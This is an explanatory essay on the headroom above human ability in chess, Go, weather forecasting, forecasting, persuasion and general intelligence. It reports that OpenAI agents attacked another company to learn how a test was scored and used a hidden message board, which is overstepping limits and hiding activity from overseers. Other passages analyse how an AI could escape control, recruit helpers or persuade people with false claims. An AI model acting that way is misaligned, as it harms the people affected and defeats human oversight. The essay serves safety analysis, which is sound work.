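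400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points.

If chess is a draw with perfect play, ratings must level off as engines stop making losing mistakes. That plateau would reflect a limit of chess rather than of intelligence. Howey expects the limit for computers to be well above the human one, so his argument gives little reason to hope that machines cannot greatly outdo people.

Top engines draw most of their games with each other. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder (2026) tested a new version of Stockfish in thousands of fast games. Against Reckless and PlentyChess, two of its strongest rivals, Stockfish drew about 69% of its games, won about 23% and lost about 8%. A side can lose from a drawn position only by making a mistake, so engines still seem to make some mistakes in fast games. With more time they make fewer. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days,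 nearly every game is now a draw.

Frequent draws between the best engines suggest that they are close to the ceiling, but don't prove it, because two engines may draw when both overlook the same winning idea. In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against an earlier version of Stockfish. Although 84% of the games were draws, AlphaZero won 155 and lost only 6. *Evaluating Engines Endgame* (2024) concludes that nobody can say in general how close programs are to perfect chess or Go. Researchers can check certain endgames, for which they have computed the perfect moves.

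### Giving grandmasters an extra piece

Even games between people and engines say little once the engine wins almost all of them. Raising its lead from 800 to 1,200 points improves its predicted score only from 99% to 99.9%. A harder test is to remove some of the engine's pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually known as Leela, have built versions for such games. In the table, "3 + 2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move:

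| Leela plays without | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 2, 2, 6 |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 6, 7, 1 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 + 30 | 1, 5, 2 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 + 2 | 8, 1, 0 |
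| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela scored 30% against Navara and 68% against Liang. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a neural network trained specifically for games with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the lopsided result that the same approach had produced against Lenderman.

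This improvement shows a limit of backward induction. A player who starts a knight down would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. If so, every move has the same value, zero, and backward induction gives no reason to prefer one to another. But against a person, some moves are much harder to answer than others. The ceiling set by the rules is the best result a player can force, and a skilled player can do much better than that against someone who makes mistakes.

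The time allowed for each game also matters a great deal. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, narrowly won his match with an hour for each game, while Leela took one to two seconds a move. The next day Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored only half a point in nine fast games, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose even with an extra rook. Nakamura also drew a match in which Leela played without a queen and each side had about a minute per game.

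The players in the Jerusalem games had an extra rook and time to think. Their average rating was 2166, well below grandmaster level, though many were young and probably better than their ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no player won with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing their moves with an engine's. Some players lost with 90 to 92%. From these and other results, Leela's developers estimate that a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook in slow games, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

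If those estimates are right, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen, at 2840, would score about 93% with an extra rook and 80% with an extra knight. Nobody has tested this in a slow match. The prediction suggests that the best human players could still turn a large advantage into a win if they had time, even though players of nearly the same strength lose with the same advantage in fast games.

In early 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first strong player to beat a version of Leela that gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, had a winning score over 30 or more games. He won by 20 points to 14 after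 losing on his first day. Leela often kept the position closed, which made it hard for its opponents to use their extra material without giving some of it back.

### How many stones separate people from perfect Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Professionals used handicaps to estimate their distance from perfect play long before any program could beat them. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) discusses an estimate that a perfect player would be three ranks above the top professionals, where one rank is worth roughly one stone. One professional reportedly said that he would not bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap.

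BobMyers also mentions a rating system that assumes a player two stones stronger wins 97% of even games, which would make a gap of two or three stones a large one. In even games, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and Ke Jie three games to none in 2017.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers also gave him a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

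The extra stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 or 18 points. A Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), puts his chance of winning at the start of the last game at 99%, but he had lost the first game badly with the same handicap. Such percentages usually come from a program's evaluation, which gives the odds if both sides play as well as the program does.

Three games are too few for a precise estimate, and other results suggest a larger gap. A contributor to the forum thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero* reports that Onishi Ryuhei, a strong professional, won only about 10% of some 200 games against the program FineArt with a two-stone handicap. Before a different series of matches in 2026, xela (2026) wrote in *Code Name* that professionals were expected to need three or four stones. Each of these figures is only a minimum for the headroom, since a perfect player might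 be stronger than KataGo or FineArt by an unknown amount.

A program can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes how researchers trained a program that beat KataGo with moves a middling human player could have countered. KataGo's developers then trained it against such attacks, but researchers reported in 2024 that new ones still worked.

### What carries over to the world outside games

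After centuries of serious play, people were still far below the ceiling in chess, but Tinsley came close to it in draughts. Long experience with a task is therefore a poor guide to how much better it can be done. Experts would need measurements to support any belief they may have that people have nearly mastered persuasion or computer security. Such measurements are hard to make because tasks outside games rarely have a perfect player, or even a much stronger one, to compare people with.

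The handicap games also bear on whether people's control of data centres and power stations would outweigh an AI's greater skill. An advantage of a knight or a rook was not enough for some of the world's best players when they had three minutes, but a weaker grandmaster with an hour kept enough of his advantage to win. The speed of events could therefore matter as much as the AI's intelligence.

Those who won did so partly by simplifying the game. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook headed for simple endgames. In his second game, Shin chose a long standard opening to leave less of the board open to KataGo. Similarly, people with more resources than an AI have reason to prefer simple measures, such as disconnecting it, to a long contest in which it can create new problems for them.

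Leela also had the advantage of practice, which an AI trying to escape might lack. By December 2025, versions of Leela had played more than a million games with missing pieces, and its developers had used results against people to choose its openings. An AI could study human behaviour in text or simulations, but it could not practise taking control of the real world a million times without anyone noticing. It might therefore do worse than you would expect from its general ability, as Leela did against Navara before Leela had a specialised network.

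The rules of chess are also fixed. Leela cannot move a rook diagonally, and its opponent cannot win by unplugging it. Outside games, either side may find a move that nobody had listed. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 when they attacked another company to learn how a test was scored. Without a complete list of moves, nobody can use backward induction to find a ceiling on an AI's ability to take control. Many real outcomes also depend on events that no player can predict, which limits even perfect play, as in weather forecasting.

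Both players in chess and Go see the whole board, whereas the people leading OpenAI's response did not know that the agents had a message board. Hidden information can also help the defenders, who may have alarms that an intruder doesn't know about.

Finally, chess players take turns and have the same kinds of moves, which need not be true of people and a program. People can enter a data centre and cut its power, and a program without a body cannot stop them by force. But a program may act many times before anyone responds, while even Leela had to wait for its opponent to move.

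## Forecasting weather and human behaviour

The rules of chess limit how well anyone can play it, and the atmosphere limits how well anyone can forecast the weather, because small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Something similar may limit how well anyone can predict people. If so, an AI's large lead over humans in chess would be a poor guide to its lead in politics or persuasion.

### How errors grow

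A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures today's weather with an error *δ*, which then grows at a steady rate *λ*. After a time *t* the error is *δ*e^(*λt*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

If errors double every two days, *λ* is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Better measurements then extend the forecast as follows:

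| Initial error smaller by a factor of | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |

The returns from better instruments diminish steeply but never reach zero. If this formula were complete, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as they liked.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives an example in which physics limits how precisely instruments can measure. Each time a pinball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²), so an error the size of an atom becomes one the size of the disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

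### Why better data may stop helping

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stronger limit. The formula assumes that all errors grow at the same rate, but the atmosphere contains structures of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm perhaps an hour, and a large storm system several days. An error in the gusts soon spreads to the thunderstorm, and later to the storm system. More detailed measurements remove errors only from smaller and smaller structures, where errors grow back almost at once, so each improvement extends the forecast by less.

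A short calculation shows how this can produce a fixed horizon. According to Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, the time an error takes to spread from swirls of one size to the next larger size is roughly proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3. Each halving of the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the last and slowest step takes five days. The total time for an error to climb from the tiniest swirls to the largest weather systems is then

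5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Observations detailed enough to cover the five largest steps would give a forecast of 12.2 days. Data 32 times finer would cover the next five steps and add 1.2 days. Infinitely fine data would add about three more hours. In Lorenz's words, the time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this limit the real butterfly effect and points out that it arises even though the equations of fluid motion involve no chance.

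In real air, friction limits how small swirls can be. Below that size the first formula applies again, so better data could in principle extend the forecast. But for air moving at 10 metres per second in swirls a kilometre across, the relations that Valadão and colleagues give imply that errors must shrink by a factor of about 10^13,700 to extend the forecast by the lifetime of one such swirl. The random motion of molecules would limit the measurements long before they reached that precision.

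### The proved part and the estimated part

Both calculations are mathematics, so no observation could refute them, but observations are needed to determine whether their assumptions hold for the atmosphere and how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory that predictability must decay "says nothing about the rate of decay". According to Lorenz (1982), the weather's failure to repeat itself exactly is enough to show that it is unstable. But most estimates of how far ahead people can forecast it, he wrote, come from running models twice from slightly different starting points and watching the results diverge.

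The finite horizon also depends on how much faster the small structures change. If every step in the sum took as long as the one before, the total would have no limit. The main objection to the model Lorenz used in 1969, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that its equations are for a two-dimensional flow, but he emphasised results for a distribution of energy typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise a more practical doubt. In simulations of two winter storms, the largest errors were in the largest structures from the start, so better measurements of those structures may matter more than the effects of very small disturbances.

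OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that in September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. The proof settles a famous question about the equations, but not how quickly errors spread through ordinary weather.

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is an old estimate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere. Later models gave somewhat longer limits. One study found that cutting initial errors to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days there and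 more than 20 days in the tropics.

### Looking for a month-long forecast with hindsight

AI weather models offer a new way to test the limit. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of recorded weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. To make a longer forecast, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting point.

Vonich and Hakim asked whether *any* starting point would have led to a good forecast a month ahead. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and worked backwards from what had actually happened:

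1. Run a two-day forecast from the recorded weather.
2. Compare it with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting point contributed to the error, and adjust them all slightly.
4. Repeat many times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and start again.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the process to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and retained some detectable skill until day 33.

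No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depend on knowing the weather that followed. The result still challenges the two-week limit, which implies that no starting point should work so well. But the adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast rather than corrected real errors in the recorded weather. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting points to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

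Vonich and Hakim weakened the case further in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), where they left the starting point alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting point. When they allowed a different adjustment to the model for each day, the reduction rose to 87%. With enough freedom to adjust, one can fit a forecast to a known outcome without learning anything about the atmosphere. They acknowledge that this makes their earlier reading of the 30-day result less certain.

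They also tried accepting a change to the starting point only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. Under that rule, the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the corrections therefore look real, though both models learned from the same weather records and may make the same mistakes.

### The missing butterfly

AI weather models are chaotic, but they don't show the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described in 1969. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing structures. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without representing each storm, so its forecasts don't pick up the errors that grow within storms.

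Pangu-Weather has four versions, each with a different time step. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The one-hour version captures faster changes, and its small errors grow much as the butterfly effect predicts, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, networks trained on every variable behaved more like the true system than networks trained only on its large-scale part, but their forecasts of that part were about seven times worse.

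So an AI model's error growth is weak evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with recorded weather rather than with another run of the model. If GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month without reproducing the butterfly effect, they argue, small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large weather systems. That argument would be strong if their fit reflected the atmosphere, but their later work leaves that in doubt.

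AI weather models have overturned one supposed limit on forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall that Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and that by one estimate it would take 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search for a past day that closely resembled today, though people took it as a limit on all forecasting from past data. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and with about 40 years of data they now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures.

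### An extra day of hurricane warning

Forecasts within the horizon could clearly still be improved. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model gained more than a day of lead time in forecasting a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds. Judging by progress over the previous 20 years, such an improvement would normally take about a decade.

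The model needs much less detailed data than the specialised models forecasters had used to predict storm strength. Google DeepMind says that this surprised scientists and that nobody fully understands it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation for other AI weather models may apply here too.

None of this contradicts a two-week limit, because three days is far short of it. The model also deals with uncertainty by calculating 1,000 possible futures for each storm. Forecasters cannot use these to determine whether a hurricane will hit a town, but they can estimate the probability, which may be enough to decide on an evacuation.

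### Chaos in people

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, apply chaos theory to the question of how powerful a superintelligence could be. There are two ways, they point out, for the headroom above people to be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that predicting people is partly a task of the hard kind. In outline:

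1. Nobody can predict a chaotic system for long without measuring it perfectly.
2. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.
3. Some of what happens in human brains is chaotic.
4. Therefore some human behaviour is unpredictable, even for a superintelligence.
5. Manipulating people is easier if one can predict how they will react.
6. Therefore chaos makes it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over people.

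The first two premises are well supported. The third is empirical and partly established. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but it is not known whether this chaos changes what a whole person does. Heninger and Johnson think it likely makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) rejects the stronger claim that all behaviour is unpredictable, since people can predict some of what others will do long in advance, for example that most office workers will be at work next Tuesday.

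The conclusion is also modest. It says that manipulation becomes harder, and gives no estimate of how much harder. Critics have two main replies.

### Predicting the crowd instead of the person

The first reply is that statistics often stay predictable when individual events do not. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simpler chaotic systems. They add that statistical prediction can fail if the statistics drift unpredictably, or if a system can settle into several very different patterns depending on how it starts. Public opinion during a revolution may be an example.

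For an AI that needs help from somebody, and doesn't mind from whom, statistics may be enough. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to a suspicious request, and nobody can tell in advance who. If the AI asks 5,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The AI can almost certainly find a helper among the 5,000 people without predicting any individual's behaviour. But it would have to ask without alarming the other 4,999, any of whom might report it. If it needs the consent of one particular official, it does have to predict an individual's behaviour, which is a reason for safeguards that require approval from several named people.

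### Watching and correcting

The second reply is that an agent can often observe what happens and correct for it instead of predicting it. For example, someone balancing a broom on a fingertip watches it and moves their hand, without calculating where it will be in a minute.

In the earlier example, where errors double every two days, an error grows about 1,000-fold in 20 days if nobody intervenes. If someone checks the system every day and pushes the error back to its original size, it never grows by more than 41%. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system on a chosen repeating path. Small nudges are enough because the system amplifies small changes, which is also why it is hard to predict.

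A reader made a similar point in a comment on the version of Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong, objecting that Heninger analysed a table with no player. The ball's unpredictability after 12 bounces does not show how well someone with flippers can play. Heninger's own remark that good players try to avoid the chaotic parts of the table supports the objection, because this skill does not depend on long predictions.

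A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* applies this to AI, arguing that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. It adds that an agent can be far from knowing everything and still know far more than people do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do but denies that those limits would stop it from outwitting humanity.

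The replies show that unpredictability does not guarantee safety, but they don't show that an AI would succeed. An AI needs time, information and some means of acting to correct course, and if it loses its access after one visible mistake, it cannot try again. People can also observe and correct. A company that cannot predict an intruder's next move can still watch its network and change its passwords.

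### Are people near the ceiling in forecasting events?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for human control of AI partly on the claim that people already perform close to the best possible level at some important tasks. They argue that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance and cannot be removed. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

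Both predictions can be tested empirically, but only if we limit the tools people may use. If the human team can consult the same AI, it can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answers.

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the *Brier score*, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The superforecasters answered their 200 questions in 2024, before that model existed, so the institute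 adjusted the scores for difficulty.

Other contests from 2025 had similar results. Professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in a spring tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus competition against human forecasters.

These results show how AI performed in 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The institute's straight-line projection was that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. A tie would be consistent with a limit on forecasting accuracy near superforecasters' level, but also with AI continuing to improve beyond it.

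The score alone cannot show where the ceiling is. If an event has a true probability *p* and a perfect forecaster answers exactly *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 9%, this is 0.082, about what the superforecasters scored. If every question had been that uncertain, no forecaster could have been expected to do better. But if most of the outcomes depended on facts that somebody could have found out, a better forecaster could have come much closer to 0. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because the true probabilities are unknown.

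Comparing forecasters gives some indirect evidence about whether they have reached a ceiling on accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far below the ceiling, although before the tournament people could easily have attributed their errors to chance. Superforecasters could be tested similarly by averaging their forecasts with those of a good AI. If the average is reliably more accurate than the superforecasters alone, they were below the ceiling. If people, AI systems and betting markets are all equally accurate and no combination of them does better, the case for a ceiling becomes much stronger.

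A small lead would still be valuable even if forecasting accuracy had a low ceiling. Someone who wins 51% of even bets can barely predict any single one, but after 10,000 independent bets of equal size they have about a 98% chance of being ahead. An AI that makes many forecasts quickly could gain a good deal from an advantage too small to notice in a forecasting tournament.

### Are people near the ceiling in persuasion?

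In an experiment from May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues arranged online debates for 900 participants to compare GPT-4 with human debaters. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people a quiz in which a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned a bonus for success. People followed the AI's advice 7.6 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, and they earned less when the AI argued for wrong answers. This is a small counterexample to the prediction about self-interest, though the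 sums were modest and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professionals.

Much larger studies have measured how persuasive AI is without a human rival. In March 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in which about 26,000 people read single political messages from 24 AI models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, which could have suggested a ceiling on how persuasive AI can be.

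In December 2025 Hackenburg and a larger group reported in *Science* on 76,977 people in Britain who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Conversations with an AI changed opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a message from the same model did. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at first. So the flat results in March reflected the limits of making models larger and having them write a single message, not a limit on how far an AI can change people's minds.

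The *Science* study also bears on Heninger and Johnson's argument. Tailoring the conversation to participants' personal information increased persuasion by less than one point on average. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them many claims, and hardly at all by predicting how a particular person would react. In the most persuasive versions, many of those claims were false. If this holds more generally, people's unpredictability does little to protect them from persuasion.

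Some opinions are much harder to move. In a *Nature* study from the same month, researchers had AI models argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. The model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the effects were closer to 10 points. American voters had heard about both candidates for months, so an AI could probably tell them less that was new.

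These studies could not have found a ceiling on persuasion, because each measured particular models with particular training. They do show that it is possible to be more persuasive than people untrained in persuasion. They are weaker evidence on whether an AI could talk an engineer into handing over a password, because the participants had agreed to take part, had no reason to be suspicious, and lost nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire.

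A closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would compare AI with experienced negotiators or salespeople, and measure whether listeners do something that takes money or effort. Researchers can ethically ask participants to risk only small losses, so evidence about large losses will have to come mostly from real cases, such as fraud, where researchers don't control the conditions.

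## The most intelligent possible agent and the physical limits of computing

Tests on people and machines have not found the upper limit of forecasting or persuasion. Theorists have instead defined the most intelligent agent that could exist and worked out how much computing the laws of physics allow. Both methods give upper limits, but it is harder to determine how far below them people are.

### Measuring success in every environment at once

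Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out their measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions by psychologists and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The symbols have these meanings:

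- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent may receive next. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one example.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in that environment on average. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
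- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

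A toy version needs only three environments, with made-up complexities. In the first, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates. The third is chess. One agent is a perfect chess program that learns nothing, so it presses buttons at random. The other is a simple learner that soon spots patterns but cannot play chess.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
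|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button pays | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Paying button alternates | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score Υ** | | | **0.095** | **0.175** |

The learner wins easily. Legg and Hutter likewise judge Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, to have low intelligence because it would fail at almost everything except chess.

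The weights in the toy version sum to 0.188, so no agent could score higher than that. Mastering chess would raise the learner's score only from 0.175 to 0.176. Tasks like running a company or winning a war take far more than ten bits to describe, so even an enormous difference in those abilities might barely change the score.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It works in four steps:

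1. Treat every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with more initial confidence in the simpler ones.
2. After each observation, rule out the environments that don't fit it and recalculate the probabilities of the others.
3. Consider every possible course of action, and work out the average reward it would bring across the remaining environments.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and return to step 2.

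If the rule "add two" takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the formula above, AIXI initially assigns it about a million (2²⁰) times the probability. It still rejects the rule immediately if the next number is 58.

AIXI does best on average, but not in every environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

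The upper limit that AIXI reaches follows from how the measure is defined. The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so the total must have an upper limit. No observation could refute this, and it doesn't show how close people come to the limit. Legg and Hutter write that a human's score is hard to know without experiments, and suggest that it might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

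No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for every environment is impossible in general, for much the same reason as solving the halting problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can still come as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses a hypothetical table of AIXI's actions over a long but limited period, so it shows that such agents exist but doesn't help anyone build one.

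Practical approximations of AIXI are a long way off. Brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

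### Choosing the reference machine

The score depends on the reference machine used to measure program length. On a different machine with chess built in, describing chess might take one bit, and describing the two button games 10 and 11 bits. The chess program would then score 0.501 and the learner 0.001, reversing their order even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter show that this problem affects both the full measure and AIXI. They describe a machine that makes it very simple to specify a world where an agent that ever departs from a certain routine receives no reward from then on. An AIXI that measures simplicity with this machine starts out assigning a probability close to 1 to being in such a world. As long as the routine brings some reward, it never departs from it, so it never discovers that the punishment does not exist. If the routine is bad enough, the agent's score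 on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, a result Leike and Hutter call "Some AIXIs are Stupid". They also show that on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest score.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters much less, because the predictor receives evidence regardless of its beliefs, and that evidence eventually corrects them. An agent's actions, however, can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent does better if it explores, for example by acting for a time as though a randomly chosen hypothesis were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

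Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but banning such machines would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The measure is still a precise account of what "intelligent in general" could mean. But even if someone estimated a human's score, a critic could change the result by choosing another machine.

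### Energy, speed, memory and distance

A real agent needs hardware, and the limits on hardware are physical laws, which experiments could in principle refute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

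1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about the bit's old value must go elsewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Some operations, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, are reversible. They erase nothing, so they have no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps alone. Landauer's limit therefore restricts computers as people build them now, but does not set an absolute ceiling on computing per joule. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, still thousands of times Landauer's minimum.

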